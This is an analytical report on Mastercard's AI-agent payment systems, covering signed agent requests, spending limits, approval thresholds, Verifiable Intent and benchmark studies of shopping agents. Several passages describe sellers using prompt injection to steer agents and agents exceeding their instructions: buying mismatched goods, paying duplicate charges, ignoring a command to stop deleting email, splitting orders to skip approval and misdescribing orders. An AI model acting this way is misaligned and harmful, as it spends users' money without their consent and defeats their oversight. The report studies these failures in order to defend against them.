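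Bundling reduces the fees. If an agent buys 1,000 forecasts from one company at a cent each, separate card payments would incur about $300 in fees at the illustrative rate, while a single $10 payment would incur 59 cents. Mastercard hasn't said on the product page what it will charge.

Bundling helps much less when an agent buys one article from each of 200 newspapers, because each newspaper has only one voucher from that agent to submit. A newspaper could wait until other agents have bought articles too, or accept a stablecoin, or an intermediary could combine sales across many newspapers. This may be one reason Mastercard supports several forms of settlement instead of only its own cards.

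This design uses blockchains to move stablecoins, for those who want them, and to store permissions. Storing permissions this way lets several companies check what an agent may do without asking for access to a private Mastercard database. Weiss reports that Mastercard chose Polygon, Solana and Base, among others, for these records. A coffee shop could therefore pay by card and its sellers could receive dollars, while the service still used a blockchain to store the agent's permissions.

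The product page leaves out how the system keeps a running total. Suppose the shop has $5 left in its budget and the agent gives $5 vouchers to two sellers at once. Both signatures could be valid, and the limit on the blockchain wouldn't stop the second sale unless something compared the two vouchers. Mastercard may run such a check itself or accept a few overruns as a cost of its settlement guarantee. Cloudflare's wallets have a related weakness because their spending controls, according to InfoQ, apply to individual payments and not to a sequence of them.

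Alchemy's part in the service is also unclear. In a quotation for the launch, its co-founder Joe Lau predicted that machines would constantly pay each other for things "too small to bother a human with", but he didn't describe anything that Alchemy would build. The company already sells blockchain connections and a tool that translates between payment protocols, and the service could use both.

### The October 2026 demonstration

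In October 2026, Mastercard published a demonstration of the service, *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* It is probably the one Roberts describes from a video that month. In the video, the maker of a granola bar gives an agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The budget covers images, music, a script and advertising on a platform such as TikTok or Instagram. Roberts says Mastercard built the tool on x402.

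The video supports one of Mastercard's main claims, that a person can approve a budget once and let the agent divide it among several purchases. This goes further than approving the purchase of a single lamp, because the owner of the granola business didn't need to know in advance what each image or piece of music would cost.

The demonstration is weaker evidence about very small payments. Roberts reports the total budget but not how many payments the agent made or how large they were. Some could have been tiny, but the advertising purchase was probably large enough for an ordinary card to handle well. One campaign can't show whether the service can handle thousands of payments a minute or what each one costs to process. A prepared demonstration is also unlikely to show what happens when a seller delivers nothing or an agent buys the same image twice.

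Mastercard executives have been cautious about demand for payments between machines. Lambert told Weiss in June that he was less sure about them than about shopping through AI chatbots, although he thought too much was happening for nothing to come of it. In November, EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* reported similar remarks by Christian Rau, the company's senior vice president for digital assets and blockchain. Rau described agents buying from merchants as an extension of existing online shopping, and said repeated tiny payments between agents would serve uses that have yet to emerge. The September option fits the first category. Its users can buy a lamp through the card system that stores already have, and most of them will probably never need a stablecoin.

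## How a merchant recognizes an agent at checkout

Before an agent can pay for the lamp, the store's website has to let it in. Many online merchants try to block automated programs because some of them copy prices for a competitor, try stolen passwords on customer accounts, or buy up concert tickets to resell. An agent shopping for a lamp can look a lot like these programs because it moves through pages quickly, often from a computer in a data center, and may fill in a whole form at once.

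Mastercard's guide for developers explains that the usual ways of spotting such programs work poorly for shopping agents. A merchant can keep a list of trusted internet addresses, but agents run on cloud computers whose addresses change often. It can read the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a visitor's browser or other software, but any program can send a false one. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks visitors to pick out traffic lights, blocks a customer's agent as well as a thief's program. *The Rails for Agentic Commerce*, a Mastercard guide for merchants, warns that stores may be turning away paying customers by accident.

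### Signed requests

Mastercard's Agent Pay has agents prove who they are using Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that relies on public-key signatures. Cloudflare and Google support the standard, and Visa's and American Express's programs also build on it.

When an operator registers an agent, it creates a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret, and Mastercard lists the public key in a directory. Software with the private key can produce a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but can't use that key to make a new signature. If someone changes even one character of the message, the check fails.

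When the agent requests the lamp's page from a store, it attaches a signature and specifies where to find Mastercard's directory, which key to use, and when the signature expires. It also includes a random value that it uses only once. The store's software fetches the key and checks the signature. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describes the same step for Visa's agents, in which the merchant reassembles the signed text from the request and tests it against the public key.

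If the signature is valid, the store can let the agent in. If there is no signature, the store applies its usual rules for bots. If the signature is faulty, Mastercard recommends blocking the request.

The expiry time and the random value protect against an attacker who records a signed request and sends it again, since the signature would still match. Mastercard tells merchants to reject any signature that is valid for more than eight minutes, and to remember the random values from that period so that nobody can use one twice. The merchant also needs to check whose directory the request points to, because anyone can create a pair of keys and publish one of them. Mastercard and Visa each host a directory for their own registered agents, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*.

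Most merchants won't have to build any of this. Mastercard recommends leaving the check to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose servers sit between a website and its visitors. Fourez says this lets merchants verify agents without new code. Merchants may only need to change some settings, although Mastercard also wants them to register for Agent Pay, usually through their acquirer or payment provider.

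A merchant that does write its own check would need to change Mastercard's sample code, which accepts only the labels that Visa's agents put on their requests and would reject agents from Mastercard's own program. The guide's example of a signed Mastercard request is also valid for an hour, which breaks the eight-minute rule. These are probably documentation mistakes and easy to fix, but they may mean that few merchants have built the check from these instructions.

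Merchants also have to recognize several kinds of signature. ChatGPT's agent mode, for example, signs with OpenAI's own key, which identifies the agent but doesn't show that a card network has certified it. In September 2026, Mastercard, Visa and the payments company Ant International began work on a shared framework. They want to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, and to agree on common certification requirements (Digital Transactions, *Mastercard Adds Tools to Ease Agentic Commerce for Merchants*, 2026).

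### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows which agent sent a request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. In Mastercard's example, those parts include the store's domain name and the address of the page, but not the contents of an order. The signature can therefore be valid even if the agent orders four lamps instead of one.

The signature also can't show that the agent is working properly. A hostile web page could trick a registered agent into choosing a worse lamp at a higher price, and the attacker wouldn't need the private key because the agent would sign the request itself. Someone who stole the key could pass off another program as the agent, presumably until Mastercard removed the matching public key from its directory.

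Mastercard's certification adds some assurance, but only about how the agent is supposed to behave in general. To judge a particular order, a merchant would need to compare it with the shopper's instructions, which is one purpose of Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Mastercard describes the exchange of those instructions between agents and merchants as a future step, and for now tells merchants to keep running their usual fraud checks.

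### Agents that only fill in the form

An unregistered agent with a virtual card number can still try to shop by typing the number into the store's checkout form. The merchant doesn't have to do any work and may never learn that the customer was an agent.

The purchase can still fail in several places. A bot filter may block the agent before it sees the lamp. The store may require an account, and the login page may have a CAPTCHA or send a code to the shopper's phone. An inbox like AgentCard's helps only with accounts that the agent opened itself, because an existing account will probably send the code to the shopper.

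Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* warns that agents using ordinary web pages have lower success rates and may struggle with complex layouts and unclear forms. A store with an unusual menu for choosing a delivery date might lose a sale because the agent can't use it.

The last obstacle is the identity prompt. When an issuer asks a shopper to confirm an online purchase, it usually uses a system called 3-D Secure. Mastercard says an agent typically can't complete a standard 3-D Secure prompt. If the shopper is in a meeting and doesn't see the confirmation code, the payment may not go through.

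Registered agents have the same difficulty, but Mastercard advises merchants to skip the prompt when they recognize one, because the agent is supposed to have verified the shopper already. For unregistered agents, it recommends adding checks at checkout, including an account login, a confirmation by email or text, and 3-D Secure. These checks make sense as protection against fraud, since the store can't tell whose agent it is dealing with. But they also make the agent more likely to need the shopper's help, even if the shopper turned off purchase approvals to avoid that.

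A newer version of 3-D Secure could make the prompt easier to handle. The cardholder gets a notification in their banking app and can approve the payment there without being on the store's website. Support for this is still spreading, and the cardholder still has to respond.

The September option probably uses agentic tokens. If it does, its agents should be registered and able to sign their requests. Signing helps only at stores that check signatures, and it is unclear how many do. At other stores, a registered agent may face the same bot filter as an unregistered one.

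### What Agent Connect adds

Eight days before the September option, Mastercard announced Agent Connect, another way for agents to reach a store. A merchant connects once through Mastercard instead of building a separate connection for each AI shopping service. The merchant supplies product details and availability, and decides which services can use them. Mastercard says the merchant keeps control of its prices, deliveries, customer relationships and business rules.

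An agent can use the connection to find the lamp, recommend it for the shopper's cart, confirm the final cost and pay with a card from any network. Confirming the cost could prevent a common failure. If the lamp costs $50 and shipping costs $12, an agent with a $60 limit can see that the order is too expensive before it tries to pay. The agent also gets its information as data instead of working it out from a page designed for people, so it should make fewer mistakes and presumably won't meet a CAPTCHA.

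The access control applies only to services that use Agent Connect. It doesn't stop other agents from visiting the merchant's public website, so a merchant that joins will still need bot filters and signature checks.

Agent Connect was at an early stage when the September option launched. Mastercard planned to begin in the United States, and its announcement named 12 companies that "expect" to use the service. Most are payment companies or technology platforms, and few are retailers. Alchemy is not on the list. The first purchases through the September option probably relied mostly on ordinary checkout pages.

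### Why merchants admit agents or refuse them

The main reason to admit an agent is that it may have a customer's money to spend. Mastercard compares blocking all unregistered agents to blocking mobile browsers in 2010, and warns that the sales will go to competitors. It also cites Adobe's figure that AI traffic to US retail sites was 4,700 percent higher in July 2025 than a year earlier. That increase shows growing interest, but it measures visits rather than purchases and probably started from a very small base. Mastercard also has a stake in persuading merchants to admit agents, because it earns money when people pay by card.

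Mastercard predicts that agents will return to stores where they have bought successfully. This could happen if shoppers tell their agents to use familiar stores. But an agent can compare prices at 20 stores every time it buys a light bulb, so a merchant that makes one sale might have no advantage in winning the next.

Fraud is one reason to refuse agents, since scalpers and scrapers can use the same free software as honest shoppers. Another is the loss of the customer relationship. When a person shops for a lamp, the store can suggest a matching shade, offer a member's discount and learn what else the person likes. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide to adapting websites for agents, acknowledges that an agent's visit looks anonymous unless the store can identify the shopper behind it. Without that identification, the store can't apply loyalty rewards or recommend products based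 on past purchases.

Registered agents can solve part of this problem by sending a signed token that identifies the shopper. The store can match the token to an existing account and award the usual points. The store still loses the chance to interest the shopper in other products, because an agent sent to buy one lamp has little reason to look at anything else.

Agents could also reduce a store's advertising income, especially if the store earns a lot from ads. Mastercard recommends removing outside ads from pages meant for agents, partly because an agent might mistake text in an ad for an instruction.

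OpenAI has moved toward giving merchants more control. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy products inside ChatGPT, but it dropped the feature in March 2026. ChatGPT now helps people choose a product and then sends them to the merchant's website or app to pay. Mastercard presents this as an example of AI companies adjusting to what shoppers and merchants need, but doesn't show that merchants' objections caused the change.

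### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep an AI agent out of its online store. The agent is part of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, and can shop on websites at the user's request. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and cited risks to the shopping experience, customer trust and data security. Amazon also had a commercial interest, because it had launched its own AI agent products that year.

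Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that entering a store without permission is trespass even when the intruder uses "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

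The dispute centered on the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send one that would show Amazon when its agent was active, and Amazon could have used such a string to block the agent. Signed requests wouldn't have solved this problem. They help a merchant recognize agents whose companies want them recognized, but a company that expects a store to block its agent has little reason to sign the agent's requests.

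In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The ban never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal. On August 4, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, an element Amazon must prove under both laws.

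The Comet browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Perplexity's servers never connect directly to Amazon's, so the panel concluded that the user was accessing the store, with the agent as a tool. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity access the site.

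The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the agent might not pick the best price or delivery method, but Smith questioned how much users would hold the agent responsible for a worse experience, since they had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks in the declaration from Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon's.

Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in a legal alert for retailers, call the decision an "early and influential guidepost". But Smith limited it to the facts of the case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law. The facts would be different for an agent that runs on a company's servers and connects to a store from there, and a court might decide that the company was accessing the store. Many agents that pay with virtual cards could work this way.

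Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It might, for example, suspend the accounts of people who use agents to shop, but that would turn away its own customers.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August ruling. The court refused on September 10, 2026, a week before the Alchemy announcement, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling settled only the temporary ban, and the panel sent the rest of the lawsuit back to the district court.

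## Spending limits and approvals, and the bad purchases they let through

In the September option, an agent that can get through a store's checkout can spend the shopper's money without asking first. The shopper then relies on the controls that Sataua reported: a spending limit, a restriction on which retailers the agent buys from, and a requirement to get approval before checkout. Sataua describes each only briefly, but ordinary card systems and similar products offer good clues to how they probably work.

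### What each control does

A spending limit can apply to one purchase or to a period such as a month, and the two protect against different mistakes. An $80 limit per purchase stops the agent from buying a $600 television, but not from buying 20 lamps one at a time. A monthly limit of $200 stops most of the lamps, but one bad purchase can use up the whole amount. A shopper would be safest with both. Sataua doesn't specify which kind the option has.

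The limit has to cover the full price, including tax and delivery, which an agent can't always work out in advance. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which assesses how ready merchants' websites are for agents, gives the example of an agent that must book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. After reading everything on the rate page for those dates, the agent still can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. A card limit would help if the resort charged the full price to that card at booking, but it wouldn't apply to a resort fee that the front desk collects from the guest's own card.

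A rule can limit the agent to named stores or to a category of store. The authorization request identifies the merchant and its line of business, so an issuer could enforce either version. A list of named stores is stricter, but it keeps the agent from using a cheaper shop that the shopper hadn't thought of. A category is more flexible but less precise, because it describes the merchant and not the item. If a supermarket also sells televisions, a "grocery stores only" rule could let the agent buy one there. Large marketplaces pose a similar problem, because the issuer may see only the marketplace's name even though the goods come from a seller the shopper has never heard of.

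Approval before checkout is the only control that has a person review the order itself. The shopper can check the size, the delivery date and whether the store accepts returns. How well this works depends on the information on the screen and how carefully the shopper reads it.

### Rules the issuer enforces and rules the agent follows

Payment companies tend to group spending caps and approval requirements together. *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI* (Currency Research, 2025), for example, lists both as policies that an agent operates within. But a rule protects the shopper much better if something other than the agent enforces it.

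If the issuer enforces the $80 limit, its software declines a $90 payment whatever the agent does, even if the agent has misread the request or come under the control of a hostile web page. This is why Mercury lets only a person raise the limit on an agent card.

If the spending limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, nothing outside the agent stops a payment that exceeds it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

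It is harder to decide where to enforce an approval rule than a spending limit. The easiest way to build one is for the agent's app to show the shopper the order and wait for a tap, but then the shopper depends on the app to ask. The card issuer could enforce the rule instead, but it has only seconds to answer an authorization request, and the shopper may be asleep. The issuer would probably have to decline the payment, contact the shopper and let the agent try again once the shopper approves.

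The check would be better placed before the agent receives an agentic token. The agent can't pay without one, so the company that supplies tokens could withhold it until the shopper approves the purchase with a passkey. Basis Theory's version of Agent Pay already requires a passkey or code for each allowance, so a shopper could approve small purchases in advance and require a new allowance for anything larger. It isn't clear whether the September option works this way.

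No arrangement of this kind lets the issuer check which items are being bought. The card system is designed to determine whether an account can pay a merchant a given amount, and the issuer needs the merchant, the category and the total for that. A list of items would be hard to use because stores describe the same product in different ways. Many merchants would also prefer not to show banks what their customers buy. Mercury's description of the transaction details it keeps is typical in giving the amount, merchant and date as examples. Some business-card payments include an itemized list, but it usually arrives after the issuer has approved the payment.

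A shopper can therefore tell an agent never to buy scented detergent, but the issuer has no way to enforce it.

### An invented month of grocery shopping

The following example is invented, and Mastercard's option may apply its rules differently. A shopper gives an agent a virtual card that it can use only at grocery stores, for up to $80 per purchase and $200 a month. The issuer enforces these three rules. If a purchase satisfies them but is above $50, it also needs the shopper's approval, which the payment system requests. The agent then tries to make six purchases.

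| Attempt | Result | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| $45 at a grocery store | Passes | $45 |
| $65 at a grocery store | Passes after the shopper approves it | $110 |
| $90 at a grocery store | Issuer declines it, because it is over $80 | $110 |
| $30 at an electronics store | Issuer declines it, because of the type of store | $110 |
| $48 at a grocery store, for the wrong product | Passes | $158 |
| $45 at a grocery store | Issuer declines it, because the total would reach $203 | $158 |

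The $90 order is also above the $50 approval threshold, but there is no point in asking the shopper to approve a payment that the issuer will decline. A sensible system therefore checks the fixed limits before asking for approval. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, the software checks the size of the payment first, then conditions such as the time of day and the permitted payees, and the running budget last.

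The budget check also has to reserve the money. Otherwise, two $40 orders sent at the same moment could both pass against the $42 left after the fifth attempt, much like the two $5 vouchers in Agent Pay for Machines. *AESP* avoids this by reserving the amount in the same step as the check, and a card issuer does much the same when it puts a hold on the shopper's credit.

The agent could also avoid the approval threshold by splitting the $65 order into one of $40 and another of $25, and the shopper wouldn't hear about either. This could happen unintentionally, since buying a week's food from two stores might well be cheapest. The monthly limit still counts both orders, so it's worth having even when larger purchases need approval.

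Suppose the fifth purchase is a box of diapers, and the agent orders size 2 when the shopper wanted size 4. The store is a grocery store, the $48 price is below the approval threshold, and the month's budget has room for it, so the order passes every check, none of which covers diaper size.

The mistake also causes the sixth order to fail. That order is for exactly what the shopper wants, but the useless diapers have used up $48 of the monthly limit. Without them, the total would have been $155, which is within the limit. The shopper can probably return the box, but the issuer may not add the refund back to the limit in time to help.

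### What the limits miss

A misunderstood request could explain the diapers. People leave out a lot when they ask for something, because another person would know it or ask. A parent who tells an agent to "get more diapers" may assume that it will check the last order, or allow for the baby's growth since then.

Agents often choose badly when a shopper doesn't state every requirement outright. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tests this with long shopping tasks, and performance fell from 51.8 percent to 27.2 percent as the unstated requirements accumulated. Models often found the useful information in a shopper's profile but failed to use it when choosing. A completed order is weak evidence that the agent bought the right thing, because some models settled on a product early and almost always finished the task but were no better at meeting the unstated requirements.

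An agent can also understand the request but still choose badly. It might buy diapers in the right size from a seller with no reviews, or buy a discounted, final-sale pack from a brand that gives the baby a rash. In both cases, the issuer sees an ordinary grocery payment.

The most worrying possibility is that a dishonest seller deliberately manipulates the agent. An AI model receives both the shopper's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it doesn't always keep the two apart. This makes prompt injection possible, where a seller plants text in a page to influence the agent. The seller can profit without stealing the card details, just by getting the agent to prefer its product or order the larger pack. The agent then pays a permitted store with the correct card, and the amount stays within the limit.

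The card controls still reduce the harm. A $200 monthly limit caps the loss, and a short list of permitted retailers keeps the agent from paying at websites an attacker has built. The controls help less when a permitted retailer publishes text from outsiders, such as customer reviews and product listings from independent sellers.

Shoppers could catch a manipulated purchase when asked to approve it, if the information they see comes from the store or the payment system. If the agent writes the summary instead, a manipulated agent could also describe the order wrongly.

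### Tests of shopping agents

Tests in 2026 suggest that agents obey an explicit price limit very well and are much less reliable in situations that call for judgment.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers based their scenarios on real purchase and review histories for clothing and hotels. Each model received a product, a request and a short set of facts about the price, the return policy and the shopper's tastes, and then chose how far to go toward buying. The researchers started with a case where everything favored the purchase, then changed one fact at a time to see which facts mattered.

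When the price was 20 percent above the shopper's stated limit, the models tried to buy in only 0.4 percent of cases, and even the models most likely to buy stopped. But when the facts showed that the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models still tried to buy it 89 percent of the time.

Fifteen people also judged the scenarios as if they were the shopper, and they disagreed about whether a poor match should stop a purchase. In 24 percent of their judgments they wanted the agent not to buy, in 47 percent they wanted it to ask first, and in 29 percent they were content to let it buy automatically. The models bought far more freely than most of these people would have allowed, though some would have allowed it.

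The wording of the shopper's instructions had a large effect in tests by Shimizu and colleagues, who wrote five versions ranging from "buy only if certain" to "just buy the best match". Some of the clothing cases lacked information on something the shopper cared about, such as fit, or had reviews that contradicted each other. The models held back from buying in nearly all of these cases with the most cautious wording, but in about 60 percent with the most permissive, and several of the smaller models then hardly ever held back. The rate for nonrefundable hotel bookings fell from 81 percent to 10 percent. This matters for the September option because a shopper who turns off approvals will probably also tell the agent not to bother them.

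The models often had the information they needed to stop. In 60 percent of the purchases they made on weak evidence, they had themselves marked that evidence as missing or contradictory.

The researchers also gave each model a short list of written rules derived from one person's judgments. Without the rules, the models bought automatically in 39 to 87 percent of the cases where that person had withheld permission. With the rules, every model improved, and the range fell to between 11 and 48 percent. This is the clearest evidence of how well rules work when they exist only in an agent's instructions.

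Agents would probably overstep less often in ordinary use than they did in this study. The prompt told the models that the shopper didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary, and that only recommending a product would leave the job unfinished. The study also didn't test the newest models. The most recent OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5.5, and it included none from Anthropic.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 80 tasks that required buying financial data within a budget. The agents made real stablecoin payments to simulated sellers, some of whom were dishonest. The three best models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each failed only one task and made no payment or budget errors.

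Most of the others did worse, and nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller requested a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agent accepted in 60 of 343 cases. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two.

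An agent can make a bad purchase and still stay under its budget, as a pair of results from Chen and colleagues shows. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had 2.4 cents to spend. Both had made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent each when a seller demanded a second payment for a document. Sonnet paid and failed the task, spending 1.3 cents in total. Opus refused, bought the document from another seller for one cent, and passed, spending 2.2 cents in total. Someone who looked only at these totals would think Sonnet was the more careful buyer.

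Buying financial data is very different from ordering groceries, and each model attempted each task only once. BlockRun, which developed the test, also runs the service that connected the agents to the models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But these problems can't explain such a wide gap between the best and worst models. At least when sellers are dishonest, a shopper may gain more from choosing a better model than from adjusting the spending limit.

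These two studies are a poor guide to prompt injection. The sellers and product listings in them were misleading in the way a dishonest shop can mislead a person, with a strange discount or a demand for a second payment. An agent that refuses those might still follow an instruction planted in a review.

### Mastercard's risk services and the case for gradual trust

Mastercard has responded to these worries partly with better fraud detection. On September 30, 2026, it added trust and intelligence services to Agent Pay, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026). *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026), published on the day of the Alchemy announcement, reported that Mastercard and Visa had both released products for managing the risks of AI agents.

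Risk information generally helps an issuer spot payments that don't fit a pattern. If an agent that normally buys food once a week places 40 orders in an hour, a good risk score could let the issuer stop most of them, even when each is within the limit. The diapers, however, look like a normal purchase because they come from the usual kind of store at the usual kind of price. The new services probably won't catch this sort of mistake unless they can also compare the order with the shopper's request.

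Mastercard has shown interest in that comparison. PYMNTS's *Mastercard's Sherri Haymond on Letting AI Shop While Consumers Stay in Charge* (2026) describes making the shopper's instructions part of the payment, which is the idea behind Verifiable Intent.

Mastercard also argues that shoppers don't need to trust agents fully from the start. Fourez, its chief digital officer, expects them to gain confidence and give agents more authority after repeated purchases show that the technology can follow their preferences, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). This fits Mastercard's research, in which people's confidence falls as they delegate more. The controls suit this approach because a shopper could begin with a $20 limit and approve every order, then raise the limit and drop the approvals after a few months without problems.

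Many people will probably use agents this way, and it is much safer than handing over a card with a high limit on the first day. But a run of good purchases mostly shows how the agent handles ordinary ones. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about buying data within a budget, but only seven of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. A shopper who had seen only the budget tasks would have had good reason to relax the controls.

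A track record can also go out of date. The company behind a shopping agent can replace its model, and the shopper may not notice. The new model could well be better. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77 percent of the tasks with dishonest sellers, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 96 percent. But if the company switched to a cheaper model, the agent could get worse while keeping the spending limits that were based on the old model's record.

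### How often an agent should ask

A shopper could avoid much of this by requiring their approval for every purchase, but they would lose most of what the September option offers. Someone who has to open an app, look at the diapers, check the size and tap a button has done much of the shopping. Frequent approval requests also protect people less than one might expect.

Yan had 113 people in the United States supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse every action, and its members still approved 40 percent of the unrequested ones. About a third of them accepted $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for, and about a third accepted a $25 airport lounge pass.

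Some of these people may have wanted the insurance. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as unrequested, even if the participant was glad to have it. No real money was at stake either, so the 40 percent reflects more than carelessness. Still, it shows that an approval step can let through a lot of spending that the shopper never requested.

Fewer, better-chosen approval requests didn't solve the problem. For a second group, an AI model selected which actions needed a person's approval. This cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, and all seven unrequested actions were sent to the participants, but they still approved 46 percent of those actions.

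A third group could set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, including spending money, participants chose whether to allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask", so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, more than either of the other groups. They got about 11 requests, compared with 18 for the group that had to approve every action, but the time they saved was too small to be statistically reliable once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

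Yan's rules had no dollar amounts, so the experiment doesn't test a threshold like the $50 in the grocery example. A threshold might work better, because the shopper approves small purchases in advance and has fewer requests to consider. But the results suggest that "ask me first" isn't always the safe choice. Forbidding a kind of action was more dependable, because the assistant then couldn't carry it out and participants didn't have to judge requests while they were busy.

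Shimizu and colleagues tried a more selective approach, in which a second, cheaper model checked each purchase before it went through and sent the shopper a request only if the product information didn't settle the shopper's main concern. It stopped every purchase made on weak evidence. With the most permissive instructions, it sent 181 requests, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking. Real stores would be harder, since the researchers had designed the gaps in the information themselves. The check also covered only missing or conflicting evidence, so it wouldn't have stopped a purchase that was merely a bad match for the shopper's taste.

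People also want different things from an approval step. Even when the product fit well, the price was normal and the store accepted returns, the volunteers in that study withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. The researchers could predict whether a particular person would give permission with a median accuracy of 79 percent, but only after that person had judged 30 to 40 cases, which is a lot for someone who uses an agent to save time.

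The grocery example gives a rough idea of how much extra work more approvals create. With a $50 threshold, the payment system contacts the shopper once during the month, and the wrong diapers get through. With a $40 threshold, the shopper is asked about the diapers and has a fair chance of spotting the wrong size, which would leave room in the budget for the last $45 order. But the shopper now has to answer four requests instead of one to prevent a $48 mistake that the store would probably have refunded. The extra requests may not be worth the trouble for diapers, but they probably are for a nonrefundable hotel room at the same price, and a threshold based only on the amount applies equally to both.

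## The record of the shopper's instructions, and who bears a loss

A shopper who receives the wrong diapers can often return them. If the store refuses, or the agent booked a nonrefundable hotel room, someone has to bear the loss, and the parties will probably disagree about what the shopper asked for. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to settle that disagreement by recording who authorized an agent and what purchases that person allowed. Mastercard developed it with Google, announced it in March 2026, and published a draft specification that anyone can use.

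### What the shopper and the agent sign

The specification's overview, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), describes the record as a chain of signed statements called layers. They use the same kind of key pairs that registered agents use to sign web requests. Each layer contains the public key needed to check the next one.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
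| 1 | The credential provider | The shopper's email address, the card's last four digits and network, and the public key of the shopper's device | About a year |
| 2 | The shopper's device | Limits on the purchase and the payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The final order, for the merchant, and the final payment, for the card network | About five minutes |

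The credential provider vouches for the shopper and the card. It is presumably the card's issuer or a company that runs a digital wallet.

The table describes the autonomous mode, in which the shopper sets limits and the agent acts alone. In the immediate mode, the shopper sees and signs the exact order and price. The signature is valid for about 15 minutes. The agent only passes it on, so there is no third layer. A shopper who turns off approvals in the September option would need the autonomous mode.

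### One order of diapers

Suppose a shopper wants size 4 diapers from a particular store, will pay up to $50, and gives the agent a week to buy them. The shopper's phone already holds the first layer. The agent's app turns the request into limits, and the shopper approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint.

The phone then signs two statements, which the specification calls mandates. The checkout mandate lists the approved store and the item. The payment mandate lists the $50 maximum and who may receive the money. Both contain the agent's public key, so a different program can't use them.

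Two days later, the agent finds a box for $48. It signs the third layer in two halves, sending the full order to the store and the payment details to Mastercard's network.

A hash, a short code that software calculates from the text of the order, links the halves. The same order always produces the same hash, and changing even one digit of the price produces a different one. The hash appears in the store's half and serves as the transaction ID in the network's half. If the store later claims that the $48 was for something else, anyone with both halves can recalculate the hash and see that it doesn't match.

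To check the payment, the network's software tests the agent's signature with the key in the second layer, then the phone's signature with the key in the first. It also checks that the $48 is within the $50 limit and that the money is going to the approved store.

If a dishonest agent changes $50 to $500, the check fails because the phone's signature no longer matches, and the agent can't make a new signature without the phone's private key. A payment sent again the next day also fails, because it has expired. But these checks don't help if a thief can unlock the phone, because the phone would then produce genuine signatures for the thief's instructions.

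The network doesn't need to know about the diapers, and a method called selective disclosure can keep them hidden. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines the method. Software combines each detail with a random value, hashes the result, and puts only the hashes in the signed document. To reveal the store's name, the holder sends the name and its random value, and the recipient checks that together they produce one of the signed hashes. The random values prevent anyone from uncovering the other details by guessing.

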